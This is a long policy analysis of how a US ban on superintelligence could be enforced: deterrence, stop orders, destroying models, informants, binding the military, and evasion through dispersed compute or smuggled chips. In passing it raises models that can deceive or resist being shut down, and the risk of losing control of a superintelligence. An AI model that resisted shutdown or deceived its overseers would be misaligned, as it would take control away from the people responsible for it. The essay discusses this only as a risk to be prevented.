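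An engineer on the same run cleans training data. His manager tells him that the data is for a small test model, but he notices that the schedule reserves 20,000 chips and writes to a friend, "I think this is the big one". In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge only if a person believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The engineer's suspicion does not meet this test, because he failed to ask about the model but took no deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

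Under a recklessness standard, an engineer who put his doubts in a message might be guilty, and that message would be the main evidence. Other engineers would learn to stop writing down their doubts, when inspectors want them to keep doing so. Congress should require proof of knowledge to convict ordinary employees, apply the recklessness standard only to people with authority over a run, and give immunity to any employee who reports a violation before the government finds it.

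The last defendant is a firm whose model is more capable than the firm forecast. The firm trained ten smaller models, predicted from them that the large one would stay well within the law, and paused training to test it each time the computation doubled. The finished model can nevertheless break into well-defended computers. The firm was not reckless, though a jury could reasonably find that it was if it had skipped the tests to save two weeks.

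Once test results show an AI firm that its model is banned, the firm knowingly possesses a forbidden system. If that immediately makes it a criminal, firms have a reason not to test. Federal rules issued in 2021 for hemp, the legal form of cannabis, offer a better approach. Farmers whose crop contains too much THC must destroy it or bring it within the limit, but they aren't considered negligent if they made reasonable efforts and the THC stayed below 1%. An AI firm should likewise be safe from prosecution if it stops using the model, reports it within, say, 24 hours and follows the department's instructions.

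### Whether the threat would deter

Fines look too small to deter a company pursuing the $100 billion prize in the earlier example. The Hawley-Blumenthal minimum fine would take 274 years to reach that amount, even if the company were certain to be caught. The European maximum of $1.2 billion is about 1% of the prize.

Dissolution is a much bigger threat to a large company than to a small one. For a company worth $800 billion, the expected loss exceeds a $100 billion prize once the chance of being caught and dissolved is above one in eight. A startup worth $2 billion would lose only 2% of that amount even if dissolution were certain. Its founders and investors might accept that bet, so deterring a small company requires prison sentences, early detection, or both.

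In Becker's formula, a 10% chance of 20 years in prison deters as much as a 50% chance of four years, since both give an expected sentence of two years. The evidence suggests that the shorter, more likely sentence deters more. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of studies and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences had much effect. A 2017 review by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found stronger evidence that police numbers affect crime than that sentence length does.

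Most of this research is about street crime. An executive who has lawyers and plans years ahead may pay more attention to the maximum sentence than a burglar does. But the smaller literature on companies supports the same practical advice. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined studies of corporate crime and found the most consistent effects when governments used several measures together, such as inspections and penalties. Congress would therefore probably prevent more violations by hiring inspectors than by raising the maximum sentence to life.

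Even certain punishment has a limit in this case, because a court may not be able to punish anyone after a catastrophe. Let *q* be the chance that the state stops a project before it finishes and punishes the developers, *r* the chance that it convicts them afterward if courts still work, and *e* the chance that courts can still act against them. Then

expected loss = *L* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *e*]

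where *L* is the loss from the penalty. If *q* is 20%, *r* is 90% and the courts can certainly act, the developers face a 92% chance of punishment. If a finished superintelligence would put them beyond the reach of any court, their chance of punishment is only 20%, however long the sentence.

The developers most likely to build superintelligence are those who expect it to be safe. They would also expect the courts to survive, so the threat of later punishment would deter them somewhat. But a government might find a company with an obedient superintelligence too valuable to close, and a president could pardon its executives. The state therefore needs to raise *q*, the chance of acting in time.

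### Stop orders and the AI Kill Switch Act

A stop order tells a named company to halt a particular training run or system immediately. The government doesn't have to prove a crime first, and a mistake costs fairly little. If an agency wrongly halts a run on 10,000 H100s for three days, the idle chips cost about $1.8 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Congress could let the agency act on reasonable suspicion and repay the company if the order was wrong.

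The Constitution usually requires a hearing before the government interferes with property, but allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a mine at once if it posed an immediate danger to the public. The owner could get a prompt hearing afterward, and the government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. A superintelligence law could copy this procedure almost word for word.

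Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It contains the most detailed shutdown power now before Congress. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The department could require a company to slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to carry out these orders and keep forensic records, including the model's parameters.

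The range of orders lets officials respond to weak evidence with a mild measure. The bill also has broader support than a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, which did not endorse the Sanders-Casar bill, supports this one.

The bill's penalties are too low to deter the largest companies. Defying a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. At the rental price used here, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the Sanders-Casar threshold. The bill would not cover a secret project without customers, because it would have no revenue.

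A ban should give the agency power to stop any unapproved run above the compute threshold, whoever owns it, and to have the cloud provider or utility cut off service if the operator refuses. Courts can then issue injunctions, which are orders that forbid a particular act. The chemical and biological weapons laws already let the government seek an injunction against people who are only preparing to break them. Because this is a civil case, the government doesn't have to prove its claims beyond reasonable doubt. If an executive disobeys the injunction, the judge can jail her for contempt until she complies, which should worry her more than a fine her shareholders would pay.

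### Destroying a model

The Sanders-Casar bill provides for destroying a superintelligence because a system that has only been stopped could be restarted from its stored parameters. Regulators have already ordered companies to delete much simpler models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

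A company that deletes a forbidden model can't easily prove that no copy remains. A 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors would have to disconnect the machines, trace every copy through access logs and backups, and wipe or shred the drives. They would also have to look for smaller models that the company had trained on the forbidden model's answers, because those may have gained some of its abilities.

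Destroying the model before trial would eliminate the best evidence of what the defendants made. For a model slightly over a limit, a court could keep one encrypted copy and divide the key between the judge and the department. For a system that might really be superintelligent, the government should destroy every copy, including its own, and keep only the logs and test results, even if that weakened its case. Biological weapons law sets a similar priority by letting officials seize and destroy a weapon without a warrant in an emergency.

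### Sworn statements and rewards for informants

Signed statements make it harder for executives to plead ignorance. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must certify its financial reports, and they face up to 20 years in prison if they willfully certify a false one. A superintelligence law could require similar statements about training runs, clusters and research. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions should also sign, so that a cheating executive would have to persuade several other people to lie.

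The record of Sarbanes-Oxley is mixed. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company with a huge accounting fraud, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the law's certification rule. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and some testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Signed statements help a prosecutor show that an executive was responsible for checking, but the executive can still claim that her staff deceived her.

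Rewards may do more to expose secret projects. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, people who give the Securities and Exchange Commission original information can receive 10–30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Scher recommends the program as a model and reports that it has paid out over $2 billion. If a reward raised each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 10%, the chance of exposing the five-member project described earlier would rise from about 10% to 41%.

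Rewarding informants with a percentage of the fine works badly when the main penalties are prison and dissolution. If an informant gets a project stopped in its first week, there may be no fine to share. Informants may also own stock in the company, and an engineer with $20 million of it would lose that money if the company were dissolved. Congress should instead offer a large fixed sum, perhaps $10 million or more, for information that stops a forbidden training run.

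The best informants may have taken part in the crime. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who helped expose tax evasion through the Swiss bank UBS, went to prison for his own role before the Internal Revenue Service paid him $104 million in 2012. Few engineers would report a crime if it meant going to prison, even for that much money. The Justice Department's antitrust program is more attractive, because the first company in a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid prosecution, along with employees who cooperate. This gives each member a reason to confess before the others do.

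### Dissolution and its bystanders

The usual example used to argue against dissolving companies is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had about 85,000 employees worldwide. In 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, after its staff had shredded documents about their client Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies and soon collapsed. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then almost nothing of the firm remained, and most of the people who had lost their jobs had nothing to do with Enron.

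Andersen was unusual because an auditor can't survive without its license and its reputation. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff found in 2013 that no publicly traded company had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. A superintelligence law would change that by dissolving companies deliberately. If the defendant were Google, dissolving it would threaten the email, maps and phones of billions of people. No judge is likely to order that, and Google's executives know it, so the threat wouldn't deter them much.

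Congress could make the threat of dissolution more believable by narrowing it. It could let a court dissolve only the AI division, cancel the company's charter to develop AI, and ban the responsible executives from the industry. Federal racketeering law already lets judges dissolve an enterprise while "making due provision for the rights of innocent persons". For an AI company, this could mean keeping a hospital's software running under a court-appointed manager and paying employees' wages before other creditors' claims. A court should also wait until appeals are over before ordering dissolution, since a stop order can control the danger in the meantime.

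The sponsors also don't address what happens to a dissolved company's models and staff. When a company closes, its property normally goes to creditors or buyers, and an AI company's most valuable property may be the model it was dissolved for building. The law has to keep dangerous models and secret training methods out of the sale. The staff will look for new jobs, as Arthur Andersen's accountants did, and a rival could hire a whole research team in a week. That does little harm if the rival obeys the ban, but inspectors should find out where the team goes.

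### Paying for what the state destroys

Companies that lose a model would probably ask for compensation. The main obstacle is again *Mugler v. Kansas*, where the Supreme Court also said that the state doesn't take property for public use when it destroys something used unlawfully to maintain a public nuisance. *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) went further, because the owners in that case had done nothing wrong. Virginia had ordered them to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, and the Court held that the state could sacrifice the cedars to save the orchards without paying for the cedars' value.

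A company that knowingly broke the law would therefore have almost no claim. A company that did not expect its model to break the law would have a more sympathetic claim, and the owner of a model that was legal until Congress passed the ban would have the best one, though *Miller* suggests that both could lose. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) would help them if the government kept a model for its own use, because the Court held that the government had to pay for the part of a farmer's raisin crop it wanted to take.

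Congress might want to pay honest firms even if the Constitution doesn't require it. At the same rental price, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million, and a firm that expects to lose all of it has a strong reason to hide a worrying test result. The Department of Agriculture faces the same problem with bird flu. It pays farmers for the birds it orders killed but generally not for those that have already died, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early gets more. An AI law could similarly repay part of the training cost to a firm that reported promptly, and nothing to one that waited for an inspector to find out.

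## Applying the ban to government and the military

Stop orders, prison terms and dissolution are tools the government uses against people and organizations outside it. They work much less well if the Defense Department is training the banned model, because the president is in charge of both the department and the prosecutors and inspectors who would act against it.

### Whether "person" includes the government

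The ban outlined in Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary would apply to any "person or entity" that develops or deploys superintelligence. The summary does not mention federal agencies' own projects or the armed forces. Reason reports that the introduced bill's ban on systems with warning signs applies to any "person". Courts presume this word excludes the federal government unless Congress shows it meant otherwise.

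The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Return Mail owned a patent on a way of handling undeliverable letters and accused the Postal Service of using it without permission. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to review the patent under a 2011 law that allowed such requests from "a person who is not the owner of a patent". The Court held that the Postal Service could not use this procedure because, as part of the government, it was not a "person" under the law. The Court relied partly on the Dictionary Act, a federal statute that defines terms used in other statutes. Its definition of "person" includes companies and associations but not governments.

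In that case the presumption denied the government a benefit, but under a superintelligence ban it would exempt the government. An older case, *Nardone v. United States* (1937), went the other way. Federal agents had tapped alcohol smugglers' phones, although a 1934 law said that "no person" could intercept and reveal calls without the sender's permission. The Court held that the law bound the agents, because general words in a law meant to prevent "injury and wrong" can cover the state too. A prosecutor could use *Nardone* against individual officials and might well win, but relying on it to bind a whole agency would be rash.

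Adding "entity" helps a little to bring government agencies under the ban, because people call agencies entities. But the summary's penalty for an entity is the corporate death penalty, and Congress is very unlikely to have intended courts to dissolve part of the government, such as the Army.

The executive branch would also interpret the ban before any judge did. In 2010, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a law against killing Americans abroad did not forbid a drone strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda in Yemen, because officials would be acting with public authority. The government kept the opinion secret until a court ordered its release in 2014. A similar opinion could exempt a military AI project without anyone outside the government knowing.

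Congress has handled the problem in very different ways in its weapons laws.

| Law | Treatment of the federal government |
|---|---|
| Machine gun ban of 1986 | Exempt |
| Chemical weapons law of 1998 | Agencies may keep chemical weapons only until they destroy them |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | "Person" includes every government agency except the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the bombs |
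| Low-yield nuclear weapons ban of 1993 | The energy secretary "may not conduct" research that "could lead to" producing a new weapon of this kind |

The 1993 ban on new low-yield nuclear weapons is the best model. It named the official it bound, so nobody could argue about the meaning of "person", and it covered research as well as weapons. Its phrase "could lead to" also appears in the Sanders-Casar bill, where it may be too vague for a criminal law. Vagueness matters much less in an instruction to a Cabinet secretary that carries no prison term. Congress can still repeal even a well-drafted limit on the government, as it did with this ban in 2003, when the Bush administration wanted to study smaller weapons.

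A superintelligence law should name the defense secretary, the energy secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies. It should also define "person" to include federal and state agencies, because courts generally presume that the word excludes both, and state universities own large computing clusters. The new AI department would need a narrow exception so that it can hold a forbidden model while supervising its destruction.

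The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill has the same weakness. It defines a developer as "a person", according to the copy on Congress.wiki, and it puts the testing program in the Energy Department, which has large AI projects of its own.

### Building, buying and using

Even a law that plainly covers federal agencies may not let a court fine them for building a banned system. Ohio sought fines for pollution at a federal uranium plant, but in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly authorized fines against the federal government for past violations, even though the pollution laws applied to federal sites. Congress amended one of those laws the same year to allow such fines. A fine would do little to deter the Pentagon anyway, because taxpayers would pay it.

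A court order to stop would be more useful, but someone has to sue to get it. The Justice Department does not normally sue other departments. Private groups can challenge unlawful agency action, but they would have to prove that a secret program exists. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs could only guess that the government was listening to them. Congress could let the comptroller general sue. This official heads Congress's audit office and can already sue when a president unlawfully withholds money. Presidents would probably contest the new power in court.

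A company that builds a system for the government is clearly a person under the law, but it might claim to share the government's immunity. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had hired a marketing firm to send recruiting messages to young people who had agreed to get them, but some went to people who had not. The law on unwanted messages did not bind the Navy, but the Supreme Court held that the firm could not share the Navy's immunity because it had violated the Navy's instructions. An AI company that trained a forbidden model exactly as the Pentagon ordered would have a better claim to immunity. The law should therefore state that no contract or official order can authorize forbidden work. This rule would have a large effect at the Energy Department, because contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos.

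A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, contains a useful definition of military AI work. In the text on GovInfo, a "covered contract" includes training, fine-tuning, evaluating or hosting an AI model for the Defense Department. But a "covered contractor" is only a company that develops or provides a frontier model. A cloud company that rents out the chips might fall outside the definition, although it is the one that knows how much computing the job uses. A ban should cover both model developers and cloud companies.

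Most agencies will only use models made by others, and using an approved chatbot to summarize reports raises no special problem. But the bill's warning signs include hacking into computers and helping to design nuclear weapons, and the government employs thousands of people to do these things. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where scientists design nuclear weapons. If a model makes them better at that work, the laboratory may possess a forbidden system.

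Congress could license a few agencies to use models with those two abilities. The license should not cover models that can automate AI research or resist being shut down, since no ordinary military task requires either.

An agency can add classified data or secret hacking tools to an approved model, and the developer's test results are then a poor guide to what the model can do. The charter system might not help, because Stan describes it as a requirement for companies. The law should treat a substantially altered model as a new system and require a classified test before the agency uses it.

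### Current government programs

In September, President Trump described a race that he intends to win, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Roll Call, he also prefers "superintelligence" as a name for AI, since he thinks "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He may have meant AI in general, so the remark is not clear evidence of a plan to build superintelligence.

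The Pentagon is already planning for very capable systems. BillTrack50's *US S2604* (2025) describes a Senate bill for an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee of the deputy defense secretary, the vice chiefs of the armed services and other senior officials. The committee would study adversaries' progress and possible military uses, and write a strategy for adopting AGI. The bill never left committee, but Congress put a version of it into the defense act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act names the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and requires it to report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

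The Senate bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, which is close to what Sanders and Casar proposed to ban on September 3. Congress has therefore told the Pentagon to prepare for systems that two members of Congress want to make illegal. However, a planning committee doesn't train models, and part of its job is to study the threat from other countries' systems.

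The same defense act also shows that Congress can bar the military from using particular AI systems. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls the act's section on Chinese and Russian systems the US government's first statutory ban on specific foreign AI products, and notes that the section names DeepSeek.

The armed forces mostly buy their models. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later fought publicly with Anthropic over the use of the company's AI in classified settings. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the company was challenging the designation in court. A customer can punish a company for insisting on its terms of use, so those terms are a poor substitute for a law.

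The Energy Department is closer to being a developer. Its Genesis Mission promotes AI for scientific research and had received more than 5,000 proposals by June 2026, according to Axios. In October 2025, the department announced Solstice, a planned system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. A Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so Solstice could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 31 hours at 40% of full speed. Researchers will presumably use it mainly for science, but someone could use it to break the ban between weekly inspections.

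The government may also acquire a financial interest in the companies it would have to police. In June, Axios cited a report by the news site NOTUS that the administration had held preliminary talks with AI companies, including OpenAI, about taking shares in them. If the talks succeed, dissolving one of these companies would destroy the value of the government's shares in it.

### Overseeing secret programs

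Congress already has a right to know about the military's most secret projects. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the defense secretary must report each year on "special access programs", which have tighter security than ordinary classified work. A new program can't start until 30 days after the defense committees receive notice. But the secretary can restrict details to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all. These members have little time and often can't consult technical staff, so they could easily miss what a phrase like "advanced data analysis" covers.

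Legislators can also be too deferential to the officials they oversee. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending started asking about a huge plant being built in Washington State to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Truman called off his investigators after Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him that the plant was part of a very secret project.

A ban should require a separate report on every government or contractor training run above the threshold. Each report should give the number of operations, the location and the planned tests. The full defense and intelligence committees should receive it, and the secretary should have no power to shorten it.

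Inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and lawbreaking inside agencies, have more staff than a committee. But the defense secretary can block an investigation on national security grounds and only has to explain the decision to Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

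Technical inspectors with security clearances would be more useful. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has monitored safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites since Congress created it in 1988, and keeps resident inspectors at some of them. This shows that outsiders can work at very secret sites for decades. But the board can only make recommendations, and in 2018 the department restricted its access to information. Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the next year.

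Inspectors could do much of their work without learning military secrets. They could count the chips and check the total number of operations without seeing what an agency had asked a model to do. They would still need security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the president's authority over access to secrets comes from the Constitution, so a president could keep inspectors out by refusing to clear them. Congress could respond by automatically stopping a site's funding if no inspector had been inside for, say, 60 days.

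Funding bans bind government agencies however the law defines "person". Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed one in an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). It would stop the Defense Department from spending money on any advanced AI system that the defense secretary finds to pose "an unacceptable risk to human control". This is the right kind of provision, but someone other than the secretary should make the finding, because a secretary who wants a system can avoid the ban by not making one.

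Other proposals restrict how the military uses AI but don't limit how capable the AI becomes. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the Senate's draft defense bill would essentially bar AI from launching nuclear weapons or using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. A similar bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, opens by urging the military to adopt AI "aggressively", according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. These rules would allow the military to use a superintelligence if it only planned supplies.

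A bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, comes closer to addressing the problem of control. According to Axios, it would require human oversight and a manual override until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold". This condition seems backward for very capable systems, because an override matters more as a system becomes more capable, and reliability on past tasks is not evidence that the system won't resist being shut down.

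Officials have also evaded funding bans. In 1984, Congress cut off military aid to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua, but White House staff kept supplying them using foreign donations and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. In 2003, Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program for searching personal data for signs of terrorism, but parts of it continued at the National Security Agency under other names. A funding ban on superintelligence should therefore cover gifts, borrowed chips and renamed projects. The chip register should include military sites, perhaps in a classified section, so that inspectors can look for machines not accounted for in any budget.

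### When cleared staff report a violation

An engineer on a secret project can't safely go to a newspaper, because leaking classified information can be a crime. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence staff report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to Congress. In those 21 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could complete about seven training runs at the Sanders-Casar threshold.

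Officials may also miss the deadline. In 2019, an inspector general found that a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president was credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it for more than three weeks past the deadline. Trump fired the inspector general the following year.

A ban should let cleared staff and contractors report violations directly to a secure office in the AI department, which could send an inspector the same day. It should forbid agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation, because losing a clearance usually ends a career in this field. The cash rewards offered to company employees would help here too.

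Officials could also ask their staff to report possible violations. In May 1973, after CIA director James Schlesinger learned that the agency had helped E. Howard Hunt, a White House operative who had broken into a psychiatrist's office, he ordered all employees to report anything, past or present, that might fall outside the agency's legal powers. The replies filled about 700 pages and covered illegal mail opening, spying on journalists and plots to kill foreign leaders.

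The order is an encouraging precedent because it cost almost nothing and worked quickly. But many employees had known about these activities for years, and the mail opening had lasted two decades. Most Americans learned of the abuses only when *The New York Times* reported on them in December 1974. An AI law should require such an order every year and send the answers to Congress as well as the agency's director.

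### What happened to banned weapons

The worst precedent is the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its program under cover of a civilian drug organization called Biopreparat. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the scale of the program mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989.

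The United States behaved much better with its chemical weapons, of which it had declared almost 28,000 metric tons. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the Army finished destroying the stockpile in July 2023. Although the work ran 16 years past the original deadline, a powerful military destroyed a whole class of its weapons while international inspectors monitored it.

That success is only partly encouraging for an AI ban. American commanders no longer saw much use for chemical weapons, while Pentagon officials expect advanced AI to be extremely valuable. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law, it also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

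A smaller case shows why orders from the top aren't enough. After President Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of biological and toxin weapons, a CIA official kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison in a laboratory, where the agency's leaders found it in 1975. An official who disagreed with a superintelligence ban could keep a model on a drive. The drive would be as easy to hide as the poison, and the model would be easier to copy.

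### The argument over a military exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that rivals may not stop. If China built superintelligence while American law forbade even the military to try, the United States might have no way to respond, and a rival years behind could catch up during the ban. The military also has to defend against AI attacks, which is hard to do without studying systems that can carry them out. Its laboratories are better guarded than a company's and have no shareholders pressing for a release. Supporters also argue that Congress may never pass a ban without an exemption.

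Presidents would add that the Constitution makes them commander in chief. That argument is weaker, because the Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Congress has restricted weapons research before, when it banned research on low-yield nuclear weapons for ten years.

The argument against exempting government and military projects is that supporters of a ban fear losing control of a superintelligence, and a general can lose control of one as easily as a chief executive can. Suppose any project that builds superintelligence has a 20% chance of losing control of it. If China has one such project and the Pentagon starts another, the chance that at least one loses control rises from 20% to 36%, assuming the risks are independent. The Pentagon's project reduces the danger only if it succeeds first and then stops the Chinese project, which may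 mean attacking it.

An exempt program would also absorb the people and chips the ban had left idle. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year costs about $2.2 billion at $2.50 an hour each. Hiring all 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, at $1 million each, would cost another $5 billion. The total is less than 1% of a $900 billion defense budget. The ban might then mostly move the work from several companies that outsiders can partly observe to one secret program.

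Other governments would notice if the United States exempted its own government and military from the ban. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would bind states themselves, and China would be very unlikely to let inspectors into its military data centers while the Pentagon kept its own closed. The exemption would therefore make rivals more likely to continue developing superintelligence, which is the risk it was meant to guard against.

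For anyone who accepts the premise of a ban, the case against a general exemption for government and the military is stronger than the case for one, but defensive research deserves a narrow exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country hold up to one metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment, mostly at declared sites that inspectors can visit. Congress could similarly allow one inspected site to test existing models that can hack or deceive. It could not safely allow even one copy of a superintelligence, because that might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

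If intelligence agencies found good evidence that a rival was close to building superintelligence, the president could ask Congress for permission to start a program. Both houses can debate in secret, and a vote would take days or weeks, while gathering a team and training a frontier model would take months. Having to ask would also force the president to show Congress the evidence, which a standing exemption would not.

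## How a ban could be evaded and what would close the gaps

Even if a ban bound everyone in the country, including the armed forces, people could try to get around it. A developer could spread its hardware among sites too small to require registration, buy unregistered chips, start from a model that anyone can download, or move abroad. These methods differ greatly in cost and in how much forbidden work they would allow.

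### Hardware in small units

The chip rules mostly don't cover small clusters, so a developer might try to evade them by combining many small clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only clusters below the proposed registration sizes. He estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

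The $1.6 million figure is worryingly low, because many small companies could afford it and 10^24 FLOP is the treaty's limit. But at 10^25 FLOP, dispersed hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster, and the penalty grows with the size of the run. The $3.8 billion network would produce a model only about as good as an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than Meta used for the Llama model it gave away in 2024.

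These estimates far exceed what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of this kind used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the treaty's limit, and Rahman acknowledges that his figures are quite uncertain above 10^26. He also assumes the developer has up to two years to finish, which is a long time to hide from inspectors.

Rahman rejects monitoring internet traffic, which would probably fail, and limiting connection speeds, which would slow down ordinary households. He favors remedies that exploit the fact that a dispersed project needs more chips, buildings and people than an ordinary one.

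One way to close the gap is to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, using the 1,280-gigabyte limit mentioned earlier. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP training run by about half and require about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality.

Chip tracking would probably do more. Owners of small clusters should be exempt from inspections, but their chips should stay in the sales records. The agency can then add up purchases by companies that share directors, addresses or bank accounts, so that fifty linked companies with 20 chips each would show up as one owner with 1,000.

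Forensic accountants can look for the money spent on chips while other investigators look for the chips themselves. Rahman compares small hardware purchases to cash deposits split up to avoid reporting requirements, and suggests auditing organizations suspected of hiding such purchases. An auditor could easily miss $1.6 million in a hedge fund's accounts, but spending $3.8 billion in secret would require many banks, suppliers and landlords to keep quiet.

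A dispersed project would also require the silence of everyone who installs and repairs its machines. If it employs 300 people and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, as assumed earlier, the chance that someone reports it is 99.8%. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training. He also recommends coordinating inspections of the suspected sites, because a dispersed run can continue after losing some of them. Evidence from one site may also expose the rest of the project.

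Together, these measures should enforce the Sanders-Casar threshold fairly well. The treaty's limit is harder to enforce because a few people with $1.6 million leave much less evidence.

### Smuggled and unrecorded chips

Sales records don't help if the recorded buyer is a front for someone else. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

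Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100s. With 10,000, a developer could reach the Sanders-Casar threshold in a month.

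The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, a California company. Prosecutors accuse several people, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. In December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against another man, Shuwei Shao, and said part of the scheme served Megaspeed and its customers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

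For anyone designing a register, the most useful part of the case is how the conspirators allegedly deceived inspectors. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), they used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones went to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported that a recording captured a broker and others swapping serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. The broker pleaded guilty in November.

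Other cases start inside the United States. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of the owner of a technology company. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), citing a CBS News investigation, reported that some Chinese-owned companies in America had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. These deals may have been legal, but they show how quickly a record of the first buyer can become useless for tracking who has the chips.

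People who violate export controls already face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders-Casar bill, yet chip smuggling still grew between 2024 and 2025. Epoch's median assumption is that journalists and authorities have detected only about a quarter of diverted chips. This fits the earlier finding that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

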